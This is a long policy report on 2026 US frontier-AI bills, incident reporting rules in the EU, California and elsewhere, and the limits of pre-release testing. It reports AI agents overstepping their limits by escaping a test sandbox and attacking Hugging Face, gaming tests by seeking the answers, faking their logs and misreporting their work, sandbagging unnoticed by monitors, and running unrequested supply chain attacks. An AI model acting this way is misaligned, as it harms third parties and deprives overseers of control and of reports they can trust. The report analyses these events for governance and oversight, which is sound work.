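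Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is clearly meant to prevent another suspension like the one in June, but it may not fully succeed. The June letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. A future administration could cite that danger again and argue that section 8 doesn't apply, although a court might disagree if the real concern was a catastrophe.

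*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for giving most of the work to a new under secretary whose office it creates in one line of the definitions. The under secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. If the office started slowly, the commerce secretary could still issue emergency orders, which don't require the under secretary's agreement, but would have less expert advice.

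#### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune (Republican), Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The bill would also impose a *duty of care*, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

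A duty of care would let the law cover new dangers without listing them all. But companies wouldn't know exactly what it required until regulators or courts had decided some cases.

Anthropic's draft gives the government the least power of the four. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The danger would have to meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed came close to them.

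A judge would be harder to pressure politically than a cabinet secretary and would hear both sides. But judges rarely know much about AI, and the government might struggle to prove that a harm was imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's experience in June may explain why it wants a judge to decide, but the company would also benefit from a rule that makes its models hard to suspend.

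#### The same bills applied to the events of 2026

None of these proposals would clearly have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The American AI Security Act and the Senate draft focus on release, and OpenAI had not released the model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the secretary would have had to know about the danger before the test started. The act could have been more useful afterwards, for instance by letting the secretary stop OpenAI from running the same model again without better safeguards. The secretary would still have had to argue that the next incident could kill people or cause $1 billion in damage.

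If Anthropic's account is accurate, the June suspension would have been difficult under the FRONTIER Act, because finding a few known flaws falls far short of a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence before suspending Fable 5, which would probably have stayed online in the meantime.

#### After the midterms

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the American AI Security Act to two in November. Both bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. No member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's draft yet.

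The Democratic majorities probably help the FRONTIER Act most. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and Trahan, one of its two lead authors, will be in the majority. The Senate draft is in a weaker position because Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda and its commerce committee. A mandatory NSA review would conflict most directly with Trump's June order, which keeps testing voluntary, so it may be the proposal he is most likely to veto.

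### Whether a mandatory wait is worth its cost

A mandatory wait pays for itself if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of the delay:

p × r × L > c × d

Here p is the chance that a model has a severe flaw its developer has missed, and r is the share of such flaws that the review catches and the company then fixes. L is the average loss avoided by fixing one, including flaws that nobody would have exploited. c is the cost of each day of delay, and d is the number of days.

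The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 2 percent of new frontier models have such a flaw, a review catches half of them, and each one would cause an average loss of $50 billion. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $500 million. If each day of delay costs $10 million, a 30-day wait costs $300 million, so it is worthwhile. The extension to 60 days raises the cost to $600 million, and the full wait is then worthwhile only if the extra month raises the share of flaws caught to more than 60 percent.

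The result changes a lot with p:

| Chance of a severe flaw | Expected loss avoided | Cost of 30 days | Is the wait worthwhile? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $25 million | $300 million | No |
| 1.2% | $300 million | $300 million | Breaks even |
| 5% | $1.25 billion | $300 million | Yes |

The two sides disagree mainly about p, the chance that a given model has a severe flaw. Gottheimer talks of "warning signs flashing red", while a sceptic can point out that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. Both views are compatible with the evidence. If p were 2 percent, there would still be a 67 percent chance of finding no severe flaw in the first 20 models. We therefore can't tell from the record so far whether p is closer to 0.1 percent or 5 percent, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on which it is.

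They also disagree about L, because a review prevents little harm if other models can do the same thing. Anthropic argued this in June, saying that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The argument is weaker for a rule that applies to every developer, because the review would also catch the problem in the competing model. It remains strong if a foreign company has already published the weights of a similar model.

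The cost per day is easier to estimate, at least for the company. Even if a developer earned $55 million a day, delaying a new model would normally cost it only part of that, because customers could keep using the old one. Withdrawing a model that people already rely on costs more, as it did for Anthropic's customers. Delays also harm others. During a month's delay, a hospital that could have used the new model to find flaws in its software stays vulnerable.

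A company that voluntarily delays a model may lose customers to a rival, which is probably why Virkkunen worries that companies under pressure release models without enough testing. A mandatory delay applies to every company the rule covers, so none of them loses customers to another for being careful. But it can still help developers in countries without such a rule, and opponents fear that China would benefit most.

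The American AI Security Act would require a new review after each substantial modification, so a developer that made six such changes a year could spend 180 days waiting. The delay would be shorter if the NSA reviewed the model while the company was still finishing its own tests. If 20 days of each 30-day review overlapped with those tests, the review would add only ten days, and the break-even chance of a severe flaw in the example would fall from 1.2 to 0.4 percent.

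Voluntary testing already provides some of the benefit, so r should count only the additional flaws that a mandatory review would catch. There may be very few of these for a company that already gives the government 30 days to test. Most of the gain comes from companies that would otherwise refuse testing or ignore the results.

A government could better balance safety against delay by making only some models wait. If a quick test picked out the models with strong hacking or biological skills, reviewers could focus on those most likely to have a severe flaw, and harmless models could be released without waiting. The government would also need enough reviewers to finish on time. If the NSA missed its deadline, a release could be delayed by up to 60 days without anyone learning whether the model was safe.

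## Reporting serious incidents to governments

Testers can only find the dangers they think to look for. Suppose a model passes its tests for biological weapons because it refuses every question in English, but a user then gets the answers in another language. If the developer reports this, the government learns that it needs to test in more languages and can warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

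According to Schwab and colleagues, a reporting duty has four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They found 27 provisions on incident reporting in the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third covers only Brazil's courts.

### What companies must report

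| Place | Event | First report due | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, under the Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU, under the Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU, under the Code | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU, under the Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
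| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical safety incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same incidents as California | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | The state |

In the EU and California, reporting deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, which can be long after it happened. The EU deadlines in the table apply to companies that signed the Code. The AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A regulator would therefore struggle to prove that two weeks was too long. Schwab and colleagues go too far, though, in arguing that nobody can breach a duty that has no deadline, since a company that waited a year would clearly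 have delayed.

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, according to the text of SB 53 on AGORA:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

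The deception rule doesn't apply during a test designed to provoke deception. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says New York's final law adopts California's definition. Illinois has a similar law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after* (2026).

A Californian report can be very short. The form asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see at most an anonymised yearly summary.

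In China, network operators have to report serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI was involved. China also has non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

In most other countries, model developers have no duty to report. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the US and China, and found no binding duty on developers outside the EU. Eight of the twenty have no reporting rule of any kind, including Canada, which is calling for an international safety board. South Korea's Framework Act creates no channel for incident reports, although a draft rule may add one. The country's financial regulator asks banks and other financial companies to report AI incidents immediately,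 but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't apply to the companies that build the models.

India's cybersecurity agency requires certain incidents, including attacks carried out with AI, to be reported within six hours. Governments can quickly extend an existing reporting system to AI, but the system still covers only cybersecurity incidents. A rule on cyberattacks would not require a report if a model helped someone design a poison without anyone breaking into a computer.

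### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in an isolated environment, connected to the outside only through an internal service that downloaded software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had guessed might store the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

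California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had been injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion. One of the models was unreleased, but that made no difference because SB 53 also covers internal use.

The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so KQED is too broad when it writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. An investigation by METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could still have argued that cheating on a test did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. METR's findings came out in late August, after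 the hearing, so Snow may have answered without knowing about the faked logs.

People disagree about whether the EU's rules cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test. The argument that OpenAI had to report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and was not a pre-release model. A reporting deadline would probably have changed little, because OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public.

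### The Australian government portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because opening files doesn't injure anyone. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California, which can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law doesn't mention foreign governments. Australia, whose files were opened, has only non-binding guidance on such reports, so it had no AI rule that required OpenAI to tell it anything.

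The table gives the dates by which OpenAI would have had to report each event if the event had qualified. The Hugging Face deadlines count from the day OpenAI disclosed its role, so the real deadlines would have been the same or earlier. The Australian dates are ranges because the reporting period could have started on any day in August.

| Rule | Would the events qualify? | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
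| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, 15 days | The state said no for Hugging Face; the portal probably would not | 5 August | 16 August to 15 September |
| New York, 72 hours, if it had been in force | Same definition as California | 24 July | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable for Hugging Face; doubtful for the portal without a link to the EU | 26 July | 6 August to 5 September |

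OpenAI's notice to Australia on 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline only if the company had learned of the event on 26 August or later. It would have missed both shorter deadlines. The weeks between June and August, when OpenAI did not yet know of the event, would not have counted toward any of the deadlines.

Other incidents became public even later. Mission Local writes that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May and that the public learned of it from Reuters in September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-outs after the Hugging Face attack, and none of these events triggered California's law.

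### Near misses, linked incidents and irreversible harm

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps of this kind in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases, from cyber-espionage to an alleged poison plot. Under these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lesser alert and three warranted no response.

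The exercise tested the researchers' own criteria, so it doesn't show how many of the ten cases the two laws would have caught. Their criticism of the laws comes from reading the texts. Schwab and colleagues found similar gaps in other countries, but two people worked on both studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

The clearest gap is *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and a technician shut it out before any patient was affected, SB 53 would normally not require a report, even though a similar break-in may harm patients at the next hospital. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, because near misses reveal the same faults as crashes.

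The EU Code does define near misses, but the developer judges whether one seriously undermines its earlier case that the model was safe. If the developer decides that it does, the AI Office will most likely learn of the near miss from an updated framework or model report. The company would therefore have to admit that its own safety case was wrong before the regulator heard about the near miss.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30 percent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The organisation chose the countries for its own analysis, so the figure doesn't represent all countries, but it suggests that the gap is not limited to California and the EU.

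The two laws also apply to incidents one at a time. If the same model carried out 200 attacks that each did $10 million of damage, $2 billion in total, each attack might count as a separate incident far below California's $1 billion threshold. EU rules require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause. Nobody does this across AI developers, so a flaw that appears once at each of five companies could look like five unrelated accidents.

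When harm is hard to undo, a warning helps most before anyone is injured. If thieves copy a model's weights, California requires a report only once the theft has led to death or injury. By then the thieves may have shared the weights with hundreds of people. The EU Code does better, because such a theft could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. International health rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, even if nobody has died. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for AI incidents that involve help with weapons, theft of weights or loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would have met the loss-of-control trigger.

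They also point to harm that has no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A regulator would learn little from half a million reports. Requiring a company to report when the share suddenly doubles would be more useful, but companies would first have to agree on what to count.

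A wider reporting duty has drawbacks too. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. It is reasonable to exempt a stolen laptop, but less reasonable to exempt AI agents that escape a test and attack another company.

California may change the rule. In September, Governor Newsom asked officials how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and in November experts recommended wider reporting. OpenAI has also asked for a stricter SB 53. According to Random Lengths News, the experts also want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which it could hardly do if it learned of the emergency two weeks later.

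### How many reports have arrived

Neither California nor the EU has published a count of the reports it has received. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may contain little information, because the state must leave out trade secrets and can't give much detail about a handful of companies without revealing which ones they are.

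A low number of reports could mean that the models are safe, that the definition is narrow, or that companies aren't reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee in the California Assembly, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The independent AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but it covers every kind of AI and most of its entries would not qualify under SB 53.

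### Fast notice or full report

A company that has to report an incident within 72 hours may not know by then what happened. It took OpenAI days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test, and outside investigators needed until late August to describe how the agents had worked together. With so little time, a company might send a vague notice written by its lawyers, or one that turns out to be wrong. If many companies did this, officials would spend their time sorting weak reports. California still has to decide how to sort information about incidents, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

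But the attack took only hours. If another developer had been running a similar test that week, a warning after 15 days would have come too late.

A law can avoid much of this conflict by requiring two reports. The first could be due within 72 hours and state only which model was involved, who was affected, and whether the incident was ongoing. The full account could follow some weeks later. The EU Code works roughly this way, with updates while an incident continues and a final report once it is over. California lets companies amend their first report but doesn't require them to, so a company could send a three-sentence report on day 15 and nothing more.

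Companies also need to be able to correct honest mistakes without being punished. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and India wants its planned database of AI incidents to carry no threat of penalty. Governments can protect companies that report and still penalise those that don't, but 19 of the 27 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found specify no consequence for failing to report.

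Even a 72-hour deadline doesn't help if the company finds out late, as OpenAI did with the Australian portal. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies less reason to look for incidents. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to record what their agents do outside the company's own systems and to check those records regularly, such as weekly. With such checks, the Australian government might have learned of the incident in June.

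## How far pre-release tests can be relied on

Unlike incident reports, pre-release tests are supposed to find dangers before something goes wrong, so the benefit of requiring them by law depends on how good they are. In 2026, such tests found serious problems in two OpenAI models, and the company kept one of the models off the market.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, UK AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its task. The model worked on a security exercise inside a simulation, without the filters that normally block hacking. In 29.2 percent of runs, it completed a *supply chain attack* (planting malicious code in software that other people use) without being asked. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being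 told not to* (2026).

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Both results can be right, since a model may behave well in ordinary programming and badly in a hacking exercise. But a developer that chooses its own tests can also choose which results to advertise. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source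 Maintainers in Testing* complains that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the company described them in the system card.

OpenAI released Astra with filters designed to block such attacks, and it monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools. It is hard to tell how much AISI's test contributed to these safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company tightened its internal controls after the Hugging Face break-in, and again when it realised how well Astra might be able to hack. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and restarted one large run only on 28 August.

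Testing had a clearer effect on GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release OpenAI shelved in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before a task was finished. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

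The company planned to find the cause and keep refining the underlying model. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter limits on hacking, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

Jain said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI had set that bar itself. A law that only requires tests would not have stopped a less cautious company from releasing the model.

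### Models that recognise a test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that detects a simulation may behave better than usual because it is being graded, or worse because nobody can get hurt. The 29.2 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to what Astra would do on the real internet.

According to Forkast, when Astra reasoned at length, Apollo Research found signs in 41.1 percent of samples that the model suspected it was being tested. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities.

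A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the company's monitors that read its written reasoning failed to notice. This shows only that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but it means that a low score and innocent-looking reasoning are now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

More realistic simulations would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent identified the organisation running it despite the institute's countermeasures. Another remedy is to build tests from records of real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. OpenAI also wants ways to check a model's intentions without relying on its written reasoning.

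### Tests that models outgrow

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

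The result has limits of its own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that nobody was defending the network and that AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections. A mistake in the router settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Test builders are struggling to keep up with AI models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, that length doubles in the five months the institute spends building one test. METR said in May that its measurements were unreliable for tasks that would take a skilled person more than 16 hours. Once a model solves every task in a test, its score shows only a minimum level of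 ability.

A perfect score can also mean that the answers were in the model's training data. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about this, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did well on that version and found two previously unknown flaws. Cheating can also make a score misleading, and AISI found it in all of its hacking tests. Using new questions and carefully reviewing what the model did can catch much of this, but both take staff and money every few months.

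### Too little effort and too little time

A model can fail a test simply because the tester stopped too early. GPT-6 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of the model's successful runs as failures. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

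Evaluators could publish how much time and computing they allowed the model, and how its score changed as they allowed more. A regulator could then see whether the score had levelled off. If it was still rising, the model could probably do more than the test showed. Testing this way would usually be affordable, since a dozen Zero Energy runs with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $5,000.

Time for testing is also limited. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. A single typical Astra run on Zero Energy takes longer than that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while the company was monitoring internal use.

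The 30 days in the US voluntary framework would be enough for many long test runs in parallel, but evaluators would still have to work out what the model did in each one, which can mean reading a great many records. When Anthropic searched its past evaluations for unintended internet access, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which it used Claude to review.

The Institute for Security and Technology recommends staged deployment, in which a company first gives the model to a few users, watches what happens and regularly reconsiders whether to continue. This finds problems that no short review could, but it exposes those first users to them and isn't an option for open-weight models.

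### Changes after release and use before it

A test result applies to the system the evaluators examined, but the developer can change that system the next day and keep the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then reversed it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

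They also examined the codes that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers, which identify the configuration that produced each answer. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name referred to a stable enough system, even when it included a fixed date. Some of the changes may have been harmless server updates, but outsiders could not reliably tell.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two remedies. The developer's servers could provide cryptographic proof of which configuration is running, though this requires the developer's cooperation. Outsiders could instead regularly ask the model the same questions and compare its answers. They wouldn't need the developer's cooperation, but a developer that guessed the questions could train a changed model to answer them as before.

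New products built on a tested model can also add risks. OpenAI released always-on agents powered by Astra 26 days after the model, and covered them in an appendix to the system card. In 2025, the US centre CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could combine these flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent to take control of the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time.

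Other dangers arise before release, while only the developer uses the model. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment test before staff can use them, and restricts access at first. But agents already act on their own during training. In September, one got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped the training run, Digital Trends reports. At that stage, secure networks and constant monitoring protect better than a test of the finished model.

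### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. It had turned off the developers' hacking filters and connected the agents to the open internet so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

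In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first actions, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real harm but admits that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

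The task was hard, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agents to believe that it had no legitimate solution. These problems can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because an agent also broke the rules in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. The software developer Simon Willison had not expected AISI to leave the network unrestricted, but did not find the attacks at all surprising given that set-up.

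Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in its hacking evaluations. In those tests, its evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but mistakenly connected it to the internet.

AISI now requires a reason for every internet connection and is adding monitoring that can block an action while the test is running. It also checks that each task has a legitimate solution. However, a tightly closed network is less realistic, which may make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. Even so, a law that requires more testing should also require companies to contain those tests, because it will lead more of them to run capable models without their usual filters.

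### What a legal approval needs

A single successful attack shows that a model can carry it out. Showing that a model can't is much harder, because a failure may also come from a short time limit, a poor set-up or sandbagging.

Astra shows that a model's failure in a test can be misleading. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model had solved none of the challenges at the highest level, "Elite". In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run. The tests were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But anyone who had concluded from Irregular's result that well-defended networks were safe from Astra would have been wrong.

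A dangerous model can also pass a test by chance. If a model attacks outside targets with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no attack in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3 percent, this chance is still about 5 percent after 100 runs. So 100 runs without an attack rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only attack rates above about 3 percent. In general, n such runs rule out rates above about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without an attack, and the result would apply to real use only if the tests resembled it.

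Careful evaluators limit their claims to what they observed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and reported "no confirmed instances". Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI clarified in the model's system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

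Current tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they can't firmly establish that a danger is absent or that safeguards will hold. They therefore give an official stronger grounds for blocking a model than for approving one. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary would have to show that a risk exists. Under the American AI Security Act, a company could treat a 30-day review that found nothing as proof of safety, even though the reviewers might just have run out of time.

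In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks hacking abilities. For Astra, a developer can no longer make that argument and has to show that the safeguards work. That also requires arguing a negative, that nobody will find a way around them. An approval would be easier to defend if it named the exact system tested and the time allowed for testing, covered only a limited group of users at first, and expired after a few months or a major change.
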